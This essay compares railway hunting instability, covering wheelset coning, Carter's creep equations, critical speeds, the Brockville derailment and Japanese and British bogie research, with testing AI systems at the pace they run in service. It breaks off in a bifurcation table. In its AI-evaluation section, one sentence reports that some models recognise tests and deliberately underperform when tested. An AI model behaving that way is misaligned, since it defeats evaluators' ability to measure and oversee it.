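# Railway hunting instability as a precedent for testing AI systems at operating tempo

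## How railway wheels steer and how AI systems are tested

Hunting is a sustained side-to-side swaying of a railway vehicle that draws its energy from the vehicle's forward motion. A coach or wagon can run steadily at low speed but begin to lurch from one rail to the other above some critical speed, and keep lurching. Slow running does not reveal the fault, however long the test, so railways test new vehicles faster than they will run in service.

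AI developers also test before release and must decide how closely the test should resemble actual use. An AI system may answer separate questions in a test but work at a much higher pace in service, with many copies running at once and each output quickly becoming the next input. If AI systems have faults that appear only at the higher pace, railway practice is a precedent for testing them at that pace or above it.

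### Wheels, axles and bogies

A railway wheelset is a pair of wheels joined rigidly by a solid axle, so both wheels always turn at the same rate. Each wheel has a flange, a raised rim on its inner edge that hangs down beside the rail, and a tread, the surface that rolls along the top of the rail. The wheel is slightly larger in diameter next to the flange than at its outer edge, so the tread is shaped like a thin slice of a cone. The slope of the tread is called its conicity. According to the engineering website Contact Patch, the usual conicity is 1 in 20, or 0.05, and many high-speed lines use 1 in 40.

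On straight or gently curving track, the conical shape of the wheels is mainly what keeps a train on the rails, as the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel stated in 1838. The flanges normally stay clear of the rails there, but they keep the train on the track on sharp curves and at switches. Wickens's *A History of Railway Vehicle Dynamics* (2006) gives the usual clearance as about 7 to 10 mm of sideways movement before a flange touches.

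Many railway vehicles ride on bogies, pivoted frames that each hold two or more wheelsets (North Americans call them trucks). William Chapman proposed the idea in 1797, and American railways took it up from 1832 because British locomotives with rigid frames ran badly on their lightly built, winding track. Bogies ran much better, but early versions were very short and swivelled without restraint, and they tended to oscillate violently. Wickens considers this the probable cause of many derailments. In the 1850s builders lengthened the bogies and added friction to resist the swivelling, which helped, although nobody could calculate why until decades later.

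### How a cone steers, and why it overshoots

If a wheelset drifts a few millimetres to the left, the left wheel rolls on a fatter part of its cone and the right wheel on a thinner part. The axle forces both wheels to turn at the same rate, so the left wheel covers more ground with each turn, which steers the wheelset to the right, back towards the middle of the track. But the wheelset still points to the right when it reaches the middle, so it carries on across. The right wheel then rolls on the fatter part of its cone, and the wheelset steers back to the left.

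George Stephenson, the English locomotive builder, described this in 1821 in his "Observations on Edge and Tram Railways". The inner and outer diameters of his wheels differed by about 3/16 of an inch (roughly 5 mm). He wrote that a small irregularity in the track would throw the wheels to one side, after which each would alternately gain and lose ground on the other. He did not regard this as dangerous, and in the passage that Wickens reprints he calls it "an oscillatory but easy motion on the rails".

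The slope of a coned tread steers the wheelset but also makes it tend to sway, so a designer who keeps the steering has to manage the sway. Engineers have from time to time proposed cylindrical treads to prevent the sway, but these treads do not work well. Without a cone to steer it back, a wheelset whose wheels or axle are even slightly out of true wanders sideways until a flange meets the rail, and it tends to stay there, rubbing.

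### Klingel's formula

In 1883 Klingel turned Stephenson's description into mathematics. The argument is short. Let the wheelset sit a distance *y* to one side of the centre line. One wheel then rolls on a radius of r₀ + λy and the other on r₀ − λy, where r₀ is the radius on which both roll when centred and λ is the conicity. Two joined wheels of different size roll in a circle, as a paper cup does on a table. If *l* is half the distance between the two points where wheels meet rails, the radius *R* of that circle follows from proportion:

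(R + l) / (R − l) = (r₀ + λy) / (r₀ − λy), which gives R = r₀l / (λy).

The circle is a large one. With r₀ = 0.46 m, l = 0.75 m and a conicity of 0.05, a wheelset 3 mm off centre has wheels whose rolling radii differ by 0.3 mm, and it starts to turn along an arc with a radius of 2,300 m. The arc flattens as the wheelset nears the centre line, because *y* shrinks. Writing *x* for distance along the track and putting the bend of the path in terms of *y* gives

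d²y/dx² = −(λ / r₀l) y.

This has the same form as the equation for a weight bobbing on a spring, with distance along the track in place of time. Its solution is a sine wave, and the length of one complete swing, out to both sides and back again, is

**L = 2π√(r₀l/λ)**

where *L* is the wavelength measured along the track, r₀ the rolling radius of the centred wheels, *l* half the spacing between the contact points, and λ the conicity. Dividing the train's speed by *L* gives the number of swings per second. For the wheelset above:

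| Conicity | Wavelength | Swings per second at 10 m/s (36 km/h) | Swings per second at 50 m/s (180 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (1 in 40) | 23.3 m | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 (1 in 20) | 16.5 m | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 m | 1.5 | 7.4 |

The slope in the last row is far steeper than that of any new cone above, but wear can take a wheel in that direction. A worn tread is no longer a plain cone, and its effective slope also depends on the shape of the rail beneath it. Engineers therefore use equivalent conicity, which is the slope a plain cone would need to sway with the same wavelength as the actual wheel on the actual rail. This value can change within months of a train leaving the workshop, even if its design stays the same.

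The formula is an approximation even for a perfect cone. Antali, Stepan and Hogan (2015) show in *Kinematic oscillations of railway wheelsets* that the formula assumes a very small cone angle and a rail head whose radius of curvature is small compared with the width of the track, and that the error becomes significant where those assumptions fail.

A more serious limit is that the formula does not include speed, so it cannot predict a critical speed. Doubling the speed makes the swings come twice as often, but the wheelset traces the same path along the track, and a 3 mm swing stays at 3 mm. Antali and colleagues prove that this also holds for large swings, as long as the wheels roll without slipping. The motion repeats, and steady rolling is "neutrally stable", meaning that a disturbance neither dies away nor grows. In real wheelsets, disturbances die away at low speed and grow above a critical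 speed because of the forces between wheel and rail and the wheelset's mass, which Klingel's geometry leaves out.

### What hunting does

Passengers barely notice the gentle motion that Stephenson described, since other jolts and vibrations hide it. In hunting, however, the vehicle's body zigzags and the flanges strike the left and right rails in turn. According to Contact Patch, this jolts passengers, wears wheels and track, and sometimes causes derailment. Contact Patch also reports that railways accepted hunting as inevitable until the 1950s, and that it limited trains' safe speed. The wear alone is expensive. Once British engineers had eliminated hunting on the high-speed trains that entered service in 1977, the wheels' tyres lasted 180,000 km, or about six months of regular service, before they needed reshaping.

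*Track-Train Dynamics* (Abbott, Morosow and Macpherson, 1975) called hunting a major contributing factor in a significant number of derailments, with losses in the millions of dollars. Such derailments can happen in ordinary circumstances. On 10 July 2014, a Canadian National freight train was approaching Brockville, Ontario, at 60 miles per hour, within the authorised speed for freight trains there, when 26 of its cars derailed. Thirteen were tank cars holding residues of aviation fuel. Nobody was hurt, and only a small amount of fuel escaped.

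The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R14T0160* concludes that excessive hunting of one truck probably caused the derailment. The truck was on the first car to come off the track, an empty flat car about 80 feet long. The investigators found nothing in the train's handling or the track's condition that would have caused the derailment by itself. The rail had a low spot half an inch deep, but the rules allowed an inch and a quarter. The truck was of an older type known to hunt, and the bearings meant to limit its swivelling had probably worn out. Speed was also a factor. According to the Board, hunting normally begins at around 45 to 50 miles per hour on freight cars with worn wheels, and at around 55 to 60 on cars with new wheels. By those figures, the same car would probably not have hunted at 40 miles per hour, even with the worn bearings and the low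 spot in the rail.

### Models, agents and evaluations

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a program that processes an input, for example to predict a value, sort items into classes or produce new text. Most current models learned to do this from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. A model alone is of little use to most people, so developers build an AI system around it by adding other components, such as a chat window and a filter for harmful content.

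An agent is a system that also acts. It can create files, take actions on the web or hand part of a job to another agent, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) identifies this direct effect on the surroundings as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. A chatbot's wrong answer stays on a screen until somebody reads it, but an agent's wrong command may already have changed a file, which the agent may read a moment later and act on.

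Developers use evaluations to systematically assess a system's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects. A capability evaluation measures what the system can do, for example by setting a few hundred programming problems and counting how many of the solutions run correctly. A safety evaluation measures the risk of harm, including how the system tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold when testers try to get round them, for instance by rephrasing a refused request. The two overlap, since a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon is a capability evaluation run for safety reasons. Much of the testing happens before deployment, the step of putting the system into operational use.

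Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A test score shows only how a system performs under the conditions of the test, just as a quiet ride at 40 miles per hour shows only how a railway car behaves at that speed.

Those conditions usually differ from the ones in deployment. A benchmark, the most common kind of test, is a fixed set of tasks scored in a standard way, but real users bring tasks that nobody wrote down in advance. Bengio and colleagues call this mismatch the evaluation gap. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the policy site OECD.AI, describes a growing consensus among governments and experts that the gap needs to be closed promptly. Casper and Mindermann likewise ask for benchmarks whose measurements of reliability better match reliability in the real world.

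The gap is well documented, but the documented cases have little to do with speed. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. The benchmarks missed a fault that a slow conversation would have revealed as well as a fast one. In a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The tests may have included the wrong questions, or the failures may just be so rare that they appear only in a large number of interactions, however quickly those occur. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and some perform below their ability when tested. Speed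 would matter in these cases only if it helped the models recognise the test.

Operating tempo is how fast a system acts in use. It has three parts: the number of actions per unit of time, the number of copies running at once, and the time it takes for outputs to come back as inputs. A benchmark can be fast in the first two, since a developer can send a model thousands of questions in parallel and have the scores within minutes. But each question normally stands alone, and the answer goes only to a scoring program. In use, an agent's actions change the files, accounts or prices that it will read next, and other agents may be reading and changing them too. Casper and Mindermann include multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and describe work on multi-agent systems as still an area of research.

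Stephenson's wheelset also has feedback, because its position on the track now affects how it steers next. This feedback is harmless at walking pace but can overturn a train at 60 miles per hour. Can an AI system likewise pass every slow test and fail only because it runs faster?

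## Why the oscillation starts at a critical speed

Equations that include the wheelset's mass and the slight slip of its wheels on the rails can predict a critical speed, which Klingel's formula cannot. Frederick Carter wrote the first of these equations in 1916, but railway engineers did not generally trust the result until the 1960s.

### Creep

A loaded steel wheel flattens slightly against the rail, touching it over a patch roughly a centimetre across. The front of the patch grips while the steel behind it strains and partly slips, so the distance the wheel travels differs slightly from the distance its tread unrolls. Engineers call this mismatch creep and express it as a fraction of the forward speed. If a wheel moves forward 1,000 mm while its tread unrolls 1,001 mm, the creep is 0.1 per cent.

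Creep produces a force between wheel and rail. When the creep is small, the force equals the creep multiplied by a constant called the creep coefficient, *f*. With a coefficient of 10 million newtons, a plausible round figure for a loaded railway wheel, a creep of 0.1 per cent produces a force of 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a one-tonne car. At larger creep the force levels off, because it cannot exceed the available friction.

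These forces produce the steering that Klingel described geometrically. Suppose a wheelset with a conicity of 0.05 sits 3 mm to the left of centre and points straight ahead. The left wheel's tread unrolls about 0.03 per cent more than the distance travelled, and the right wheel's about 0.03 per cent less. The rails therefore push the left wheel forward and the right wheel back, with about 3,000 newtons each, and these two forces turn the wheelset to the right. Creep also acts sideways. When a wheelset points to the right but is not yet moving to the right, the rails push it sideways until its motion matches its heading.

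The physicist Osborne Reynolds had already described creep in the belts that drive machinery and noted that it also applied to rolling wheels. According to Wickens, Carter's use of creep was the crucial step in finding the cause of hunting. In 1916 Carter stated without derivation that the forces were proportional to the creep. Ten years later he calculated the coefficient of proportionality from Heinrich Hertz's theory of how elastic bodies flatten against each other.

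### Carter's two equations

Carter, an electrical engineer with a Cambridge degree in mathematics, came to the problem through electric locomotives. Steam locomotives for fast trains had a guiding bogie at the front, so their two ends were different. Builders had learned from experience that symmetrical engines rode badly at speed, but the designers of the first electric locomotives seem to have forgotten this. They built symmetrical machines, which could run equally well in either direction, and many swayed violently at high speed.

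His equations describe a bogie with two wheelsets held rigidly in a frame. Besides rolling forward, the bogie can shift sideways by a distance *y* or yaw (turn) through a small angle ψ.

**mÿ + 4f(ẏ/V − ψ) = Y**

**Iψ̈ + 4f(l² + h²)ψ̇/V + 4flλy/r₀ = G**

A dot means a rate of change with time, and two dots mean an acceleration. The bogie has mass *m* and moment of inertia *I*, which measures how hard it is to turn. *V* is the forward speed and *h* is half the distance between the two axles. As in Klingel's formula, *l* is half the spacing of the contact points, λ is the conicity and r₀ is the rolling radius. *Y* is any sideways force from the rest of the vehicle, and *G* is any turning moment from it. The factor of 4 appears because the bogie has four wheels.

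The first equation describes the bogie's sideways motion. Its first term, mÿ, is mass times sideways acceleration. The term in brackets is the sideways creep, the difference between the direction the bogie moves (ẏ/V) and the direction it points (ψ). If the two match, the wheels roll without sideways creep and the force is zero. If the bogie points left without moving left, the rails push it left.

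In the second equation, Iψ̈ is the inertia that resists changes in the rate of turning. The term with ψ̇/V is a drag, which arises because each wheel has to slide a little along or across its rail when the bogie turns, and creep forces oppose that sliding. The last term, 4flλy/r₀, is the steering moment from the coned wheels, and it grows with the bogie's distance from the centre line.

Forward speed appears in the equations only as a divisor of ẏ and ψ̇, in the two drag terms that oppose motion. A sideways drift of 1 cm per second is a creep of 0.1 per cent at 10 m/s but only 0.02 per cent at 50 m/s, so the rails resist the same drift with a fifth of the force. The steering moment does not weaken as speed rises. At low speed the drag terms dominate, inertia hardly matters and the equations reduce to Klingel's sine wave.

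The equations also allow the bogie to take energy from the train's forward motion. A spring joining two weights pulls on both equally and can only return energy already stored in it. In Carter's equations, displacement produces a turning moment and yaw produces a sideways force, but the two coupling terms have opposite signs. The rails can therefore do net work on the bogie over a complete swing. This energy comes from whatever keeps the train moving, so it is available as long as the train runs.

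### Why a free wheelset is never stable

The simplest case is a single wheelset. It has two wheels instead of four and no second axle, so 2*f* replaces 4*f* and *h* disappears. Let a spring of stiffness *k* resist yaw, and let the frame at the other end of the spring run perfectly straight. The equations become:

mÿ + 2f(ẏ/V − ψ) = 0

Iψ̈ + 2fl²ψ̇/V + kψ + 2flλy/r₀ = 0

To find out whether a disturbance grows, suppose that *y* and ψ both change with time as e^(st). If *s* has a positive real part, the disturbance grows. If every possible *s* has a negative real part, it dies away. Substituting this form into the equations leaves a polynomial in *s*:

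a₀s⁴ + a₁s³ + a₂s² + a₃s + a₄ = 0

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| a₀ | mI |
| a₁ | (2f/V)(ml² + I) |
| a₂ | mk + 4f²l²/V² |
| a₃ | 2fk/V |
| a₄ | 4f²lλ/r₀ |

Edward Routh had shown in a prize essay of 1877 how to test such a polynomial without solving it. For one of this degree, the motion is stable if all five coefficients are positive and

a₁a₂a₃ > a₀a₃² + a₁²a₄.

Without the spring, *k* is zero and so is a₃. The left side of the condition is then zero, while the right side still contains a₁²a₄, which is positive for any coned wheel. The condition therefore fails for every *V*, so an unrestrained wheelset is unstable at every speed. Carter's rigid bogie is unstable for the same reason if nothing restrains its swivelling.

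The oscillation grows very slowly at low speed, which is consistent with the easy motion that Stephenson saw. For the wheelset in the example below, with no spring, each swing at walking pace is about 0.05 per cent larger than the last. At 36 km/h, each swing is about 2.5 per cent larger, which a little friction in the suspension can still cancel.

### The critical speed

With the spring in place, Routh's condition holds up to a certain speed and fails above it. Multiplying out the coefficients and dropping one small term gives the linear critical speed, above which even a very small disturbance grows:

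**V = l√(r₀k / (λl(ml² + I)))**

In *Roller Rigs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues derive a longer version that also includes sideways springs and the effect of the vehicle's weight. It reduces to this one when only the yaw spring remains.

As an illustration with invented but reasonable numbers, let r₀ be 0.46 m, *l* 0.75 m, the mass 1,500 kg, the moment of inertia 800 kg m² and the yaw stiffness 1 million newton metres per radian.

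| Conicity | Wavelength of a swing | Critical speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.5 m | 233 km/h |
| 0.1 | 11.7 m | 165 km/h |
| 0.2 | 8.3 m | 117 km/h |
| 0.3 | 6.7 m | 95 km/h |

Every row uses the same wheelset, spring and track gauge. If wear raises the conicity from 0.1 to 0.3, the critical speed falls from 165 to 95 km/h, and the vehicle would fail a test at 120 km/h that it passed when new. Doubling the spring stiffness raises the critical speed by only 41 per cent.

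The creep coefficient is missing from the formula, although creep makes the instability possible. The coefficient appears only in the term dropped above, which changes the answer by less than half a per cent in the 165 km/h case. This is convenient, since the coefficient varies with the load and the shape of the contact patch.

The spring holds the wheelset straighter than the cones would steer it, so the wheelset crosses the centre line at a shallower angle and the next swing is smaller. Inertia carries the wheelset past the path that the cones would give it, which makes the next swing larger. The effect of inertia grows with the square of the swing frequency, while the spring's stays the same. For this wheelset, the two effects balance at 3.9 swings per second, the frequency at the critical speed in all four rows. A wheelset with steeper cones reaches that frequency at a lower speed.

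The formula assumes that the frame runs straight, so it fails for very stiff springs. These make the wheelsets and the frame swing together as one rigid body, as in Carter's bogie. Wickens describes an optimum stiffness for a bogie, which depends in a complicated way on conicity and creep. Stiff springs also make it harder for the wheelsets to steer round curves.

### Resonance, rare events and broken parts

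Wickens (1963), in *The equations of motion of a four wheeled railway vehicle*, calls hunting a self-excited oscillation, meaning that the vehicle's own motion draws in the energy that sustains it. Hunting needs only a small initial disturbance, and it gets worse as the train goes faster. Some violent swaying comes instead from resonance with rough track. Evenly spaced dips can make a vehicle rock strongly at the speed where it meets them at its own natural frequency. Resonance depends on this outside rhythm, so it stops on smooth track, and a train can often get rid of it by going faster.

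Contact Patch explains that the oscillations grow sharply when the frequency of Klingel's motion equals the natural frequency of the wheelset on its springs. The two match at the 3.9 swings per second given above. This resembles resonance, but Klingel's motion comes from the wheelset itself rather than the track, and the oscillations continue to grow at speeds above the one where the frequencies match.

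Nor is hunting a rare event that a long enough test would catch. If a fault strikes once in a million kilometres on average, a test of ten million kilometres will almost certainly find it. Below the critical speed, however, each swing of the wheelset is smaller than the last, and further distance only gives a disturbance more time to disappear. Take the example wheelset with a conicity of 0.1 and a creep coefficient of 10 million newtons:

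| Speed | Share of critical speed | Change in each swing | A 3 mm disturbance after ten swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 km/h | 50% | 32% smaller | 0.06 mm |
| 124 km/h | 75% | 20% smaller | 0.3 mm |
| 148 km/h | 90% | 9% smaller | 1.1 mm |
| 181 km/h | 110% | 10% larger | 8 mm |

This wheelset could run for a year at 82 km/h without hunting, but at 181 km/h its oscillation would grow until the flanges touched the rails in a little over two seconds, within about 120 m of track.

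Wheels wear with mileage, which raises their conicity and lowers the critical speed, so a vehicle can be less stable at the end of a long test than at the start. The calculation of the linear critical speed holds only for small disturbances, and a large enough disturbance can start hunting at a somewhat lower speed.

A vehicle can also hunt without a broken part. Every wheelset in the conicity table is in working order, and each has a critical speed. Damage changes that speed, as the worn truck bearings at Brockville probably did. *Acceleration data-based robust on-board monitoring of hunting proximity in railway vehicles* (Kritikakos, Fassois and Sakellariou, 2026) gives figures from a computer model based on an Athens Metro vehicle. In good condition, the simulated vehicle starts to hunt at 437 km/h. A 20 per cent loss of stiffness and damping at one corner of the leading bogie lowers this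 to 418 km/h, and wheels worn hollow by about 1.5 mm lower it to 399 km/h.

### A warning below the threshold

Hunting does not occur at low speeds, but measurements taken below the critical speed can show that the threshold is near. In the table above, the wheelset is stable at both 82 and 148 km/h, and passengers might notice no difference, but the swings shrink by 32 per cent at the lower speed and by only 9 per cent at the higher one. An engineer who measures how fast disturbances die away at several speeds can estimate the speed at which they will no longer do so.

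Kritikakos and his co-workers tried to estimate, from inside a moving train, how far its speed was below the onset of hunting. Their method fits a simplified model of the vehicle to 80 seconds of readings from 22 accelerometers, then uses the model to calculate the maximum Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two almost identical motions draw together or move apart. The exponent is negative when disturbances die away and rises towards zero as hunting approaches. The method then assigns the result to one of eight 10 km/h bands, which cover speeds from 5 to 85 km/h below the onset.

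The method identified the correct band in 97 per cent of 480 simulated runs, and its errors were all in a neighbouring band. On worn track, accuracy fell to 89 per cent. A method that learned the dynamics from the data, without a physical model of the vehicle, was correct 49 per cent of the time on the same runs.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Kritikakos and colleagues chose the band boundaries that gave the best score on the same runs they then scored. The fitted model is also a simplified version of the simulator that produced the readings, and a real train would not match it so well. The researchers call the work exploratory and say that experiments must follow. Even so, the exponent rises towards zero, as the theory predicts. An ordinary record of ride comfort would not be enough to detect this rise, because the method depends on knowing in advance which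 motion may become unstable.

### From aircraft wings to bogies

Carter's theory had little effect on railway practice for two decades. The algebra was long, few mechanical engineers had the training for it, and experimental support was thin. The theory did explain some things that engineers already knew. For instance, Carter calculated that a completely symmetrical locomotive with six driving wheels and no guiding wheels was unstable at all speeds, and railways used such engines mainly for slow freight trains.

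Aircraft engineers were meanwhile working on a similar problem, called flutter. An aeroplane wing can bend up and down and twist. Twisting changes the lift, which bends the wing, and bending can twist it in turn. Above a critical airspeed, the two motions can draw energy from the passing air and amplify each other until the wing breaks. The equations for flutter have much the same form as those for a hunting wheelset.

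Tadashi Matsudaira had worked on flutter for the Japanese navy. A book review, *Engineering War and Peace in Modern Japan by Takashi Nishiyama*, credits him with reducing flutter in the Zero fighter. After the war he joined the research institute of Japanese National Railways, which was trying to speed up its freight trains. The railway's short two-axle wagons hunted at low speeds and often derailed. *Cross-Disciplinary Technology Transfer in Trans-World War II Japan* argues that the movement of engineers like him was pivotal in transferring knowledge from aircraft to railways. In 1974 Matsudaira published an article titled *From Zero Fighter to Bullet Train*.

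He tested scale models on a roller rig, on which a vehicle stays in one place while its wheels turn on rotating rollers with rims shaped like rails. The Great Western Railway had built such a rig at Swindon in 1904 to measure the pulling power of locomotives. A rig is useful for studying hunting because its rollers can be smooth and true. His tests and calculations showed that hunting was self-excited and did not come from uneven rails, and that elastic restraint of the wheelset has a stabilising effect. His paper was in Japanese, and few people in the West noticed it.

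The institute had a full-scale rig with two axles by 1957 and began testing bogies on a newer one in about 1960. These tests guided the design of the bogies for the first Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka that opened in 1964. Matsudaira's *Hunting Problem of High-Speed Railway Vehicles with Special Reference to Bogie Design* describes a model, then bogies on the testing plant, then prototype cars on a finished section of the line. Even after the calculations and rig tests, the prototype bogies occasionally hunted on the track. The bogie he finally designed ran very steadily at 246 km/h, well above the service speeds of the time.

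### A competition without a winner

In the 1950s the international railway research office, ORE, held a competition for the best analysis of the stability of a two-axle vehicle. The rules stressed nonlinear effects, such as the curved shapes of worn wheels, which many engineers still believed must cause hunting. All three prize-winning papers, by de Possel, Boutefoy and Matsudaira, instead used linear equations like Carter's.

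Matsudaira's paper, which came third, was the only one that included springs between wheelset and frame both along and across the track, the feature on which later designs depended. He plotted the speeds at which a steady oscillation was possible, but mistook one region of the chart for a second stable zone, which a vehicle could reach by passing through a little mild hunting at low speed. Later calculations showed that the instability persists in that zone, although it grows more slowly as speed rises. His advice could still work, because damping in the suspension, which he had left out, can eliminate the low-speed hunting.

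Wickens calls the results of the competition inconclusive. Railway engineers remained reluctant to accept the theory, and he grants that they may have had good reason, because the calculations of the time had to leave out so much.

### The British experiments

British Railways then had the same problem as the Japanese. As its freight trains became faster in the early 1960s, more and more short two-axle wagons derailed. Engineers modified the suspensions and tested them, without success. The railway's research department at Derby formed a team to study the problem and recruited Wickens from the aerospace industry to lead it, so his history of this period is a participant's account.

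The team chose the two-axle wagon because it was the simplest complete vehicle and could also stand in for a bogie. Seven equations described its motion, covering sideways movement and yaw for each wheelset and the body, and roll for the body. They solved the equations with early computers and checked the answers in stages. They first tested a one-fifth-scale model on a roller rig, with masses and springs scaled to match, and its behaviour agreed satisfactorily with the calculations. They then ran the same model on a model track.

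The team then tested full-size wagons on a track with deliberate imperfections. Standard wagons had such low critical speeds that the team could let the hunting develop fully and record the forces. A simulation based on careful measurements of the wagons' springs and friction reproduced both the speed at which hunting began and the size and frequency of the swaying afterwards. This was stronger evidence than a correct critical speed alone, because a wrong theory can predict one number correctly by luck.

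The theory also suggested a cure. Matsudaira's bogies used stiff restraint, but the Derby team gave the longer wagons a fairly soft suspension with carefully chosen sideways damping. This removed a low-speed instability in which the wagon's body swayed, which had contributed heavily to the derailments. The wheelsets still became unstable, but only at a much higher speed.

To test the idea, the researchers built HSFV-1, an experimental four-wheeled vehicle with an adjustable suspension. Hobbs (1967), in *The lateral stability of experimental four-wheeled vehicle*, calculated its stability from an enlarged model and compared the results with its behaviour on the rig and on track. The vehicle's critical speed was 225 km/h. The published calculations used a conicity of 0.27 and, in one case, a yaw stiffness of 5.88 million newton metres. With those two values and the masses from the earlier illustration,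 the one-wheelset formula gives about 240 km/h. The agreement is partly luck, since the real masses may well have differed, but it suggests that the short formula accounts for much of what set the critical speed.

*Detection of vehicle hunting using random process analysis techniques* (May, 1970) reports track tests in which the team ran a later version of the vehicle, HSFV1A, above its critical speed. The researchers recorded the sideways movement of its wheelsets, which let them try out their detection methods on real hunting.

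### Where the rig and the track disagreed

For HSFV-1, rig tests, track tests and calculations showed the same effect of damping on stability, but the numbers did not match exactly. Wickens attributes the mismatch to the rollers, which change how wheel and rail fit together, and concludes that the theory needed refinement to allow for them. Derby built a larger rig, but track tests soon replaced it for this kind of work.

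Zhang and colleagues found that the critical speed of a Chinese high-speed passenger car was 40 to 60 km/h lower on a roller rig than on rails, and they give two reasons. The roller's curvature makes the contact patch smaller and lowers the creep coefficient in the direction of travel by about 20 per cent. A wheelset that turns slightly on top of a roller also tends to turn further, an effect that is close to zero on flat rail. In the formula for the critical speed, this tendency has the same effect as a less stiff yaw spring.

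*Study on dynamic performance of high-speed railway vehicle using roller rig* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also reports lower critical speeds on a full-scale rig than in track simulations. The gap was widest when the conicity was very high or very low, or when the yaw dampers had failed. With a healthy suspension and moderate conicity, rig and track showed the same trends. In these comparisons the rig underestimates the critical speed, which is the safer error, but the error is greatest for worn or faulty vehicles, and no fixed correction will convert a rig speed into a track speed. The operators of the Munich rig instead adjusted the rollers, widening their gauge or tilting them until they had the equivalent conicity they needed.

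## Why one vehicle has more than one critical speed

A vehicle can hunt below its linear critical speed if something pushes the wheels far enough off centre. It then keeps hunting until it slows to a second, lower critical speed. Carter's equations cannot predict this because they treat the wheel as a plain cone, put no limit on creep forces and leave out the flanges.

### How hunting settles at a fixed size

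In the linear equations, the swings of an unstable wheelset grow forever. On a real railway, friction limits the creep forces, and a flange soon strikes the rail and pushes the wheel back. Bustos, Tomas-Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the nonlinear hunting stability of a high-speed train bogie* that this contact keeps the bogie on the track, although it may not prevent a derailment if the motion is too violent. The swings settle at the size where the wheelset loses as much energy in each swing as it draws from the train's forward motion. This self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size is called a limit cycle.

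Within a range of speeds, many railway vehicles behave like a pendulum clock, which also runs in a limit cycle. Whether a stopped clock starts running depends on how hard the pendulum is pushed. The motion from a slight nudge dies away, but a firmer push starts the mechanism, which then gives the pendulum a small kick at every swing. The pendulum soon swings by its usual amount, however hard the push was.

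### Why a large swing can grow where a small one dies away

One cause is the shape of the wheel. To calculate its equivalent conicity, the slope of the matching plain cone, engineers choose a size of swing, ŷ, and average the difference between the two wheels' rolling radii, Δr, over one complete swing:

**λₑ = (1 / 2πŷ) ∫ Δr(ŷ sin φ) sin φ dφ**

The angle φ runs from 0 to 2π. For a plain cone, Δr is 2λy, so the formula gives λ for a swing of any size. Many real treads get steeper towards the flange, so their equivalent conicity increases with the size of the swing. Engineers usually quote the value for a swing of 3 mm.

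As an invented example, let Δr be 2(λ₀y + cy³), with λ₀ equal to 0.1 and c equal to 0.0074 per square millimetre. The integral then gives λ₀ + ¾cŷ². Putting the result into the earlier formula for a single wheelset gives a different critical speed for each size of swing:

| Size of swing | Equivalent conicity | Speed above which such a swing grows |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.10 | 165 km/h |
| 3 mm | 0.15 | 135 km/h |
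| 6 mm | 0.30 | 95 km/h |

At 120 km/h, a 1 mm swing of this wheelset dies away and a 6 mm swing grows.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Polach and Kaiser (2012), in *Comparison of Methods Analyzing Bifurcation and Hunting of Complex Rail Vehicle Models*, note that engineers usually average only the wheel shape in this way and ignore the limit on creep forces, which also matters a great deal. Parts of the suspension can have a similar effect. Many coaches have yaw dampers, which are hydraulic cylinders that resist the bogie's swivelling. Each has a valve that opens when the force reaches a set level, so the damper resists a violent swing proportionally less than a gentle one.

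True and Jensen (1994), in *Chaos and Asymmetry in Railway Vehicle Dynamics*, computed the behaviour of one bogie with two different wheel profiles. With plain conical wheels and a stiff spring representing each flange, small disturbances grew above 65.4 m/s (235 km/h), and hunting could persist at speeds down to 63.6 m/s (229 km/h). With the profiles of real Danish wheels and standard rails, these speeds were 50.2 m/s (181 km/h) and 41.1 m/s (148 km/h). The realistic profiles lowered both speeds and widened the gap between them from 3 to 18 per cent of the higher speed.

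### The bifurcation diagram

A bifurcation is a point where a system's possible motions change in number or stability. At the linear critical speed, steady running becomes unstable and an oscillation branches off from it. This is called a Hopf bifurcation. *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) describes its two forms in general terms. In the supercritical form, the oscillation exists only above the critical point and grows gradually from zero. In the subcritical form, the oscillation also exists for some distance below the critical point, and its size jumps when the system passes that point.

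A short equation for the size of the swing, *a*, covers both forms:

**da/dt = εa + αa³ − βa⁵**

Here ε is negative below the linear critical speed and positive above it, so its sign determines whether very small swings die out or grow. The sign of α determines the type of bifurcation. If α is negative, larger swings lose more energy and the onset is gradual, whereas if α is positive, they draw in extra energy and the onset is a jump. The last term, with a positive β, represents whatever finally stops the growth, such as the flanges.

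The swing stays the same size when the right-hand side is zero. Apart from *a* = 0, which is steady running, this happens when

a² = (α ± √(α² + 4βε)) / 2β.

If α is positive and ε is slightly below zero, both signs give a real answer. The larger answer is the size of the hunting motion. The smaller one is a threshold: a swing below it shrinks to nothing, and a swing above it grows into hunting. Suppose that a vehicle has critical speeds of 150 and 180 km/h, close to those of True and Jensen's second bogie, that ε rises in step with speed, and that hunting measures 8 mm at 180 km/h. The equation then gives these values:

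| Speed | Smallest swing that starts hunting | Size of hunting once it has started |
|---|---|---|
| 140 km/h | None | Hunting dies away |
| 151 km/h | 5.1 mm | 6.2 mm |
| 165 km/h | 3.1 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 175 km/h | 1.7 mm | 7.8 mm |
| 179 km/h | 0.7 mm | 8.0 mm |
| 190 km/h | Any | 8.3 mm |

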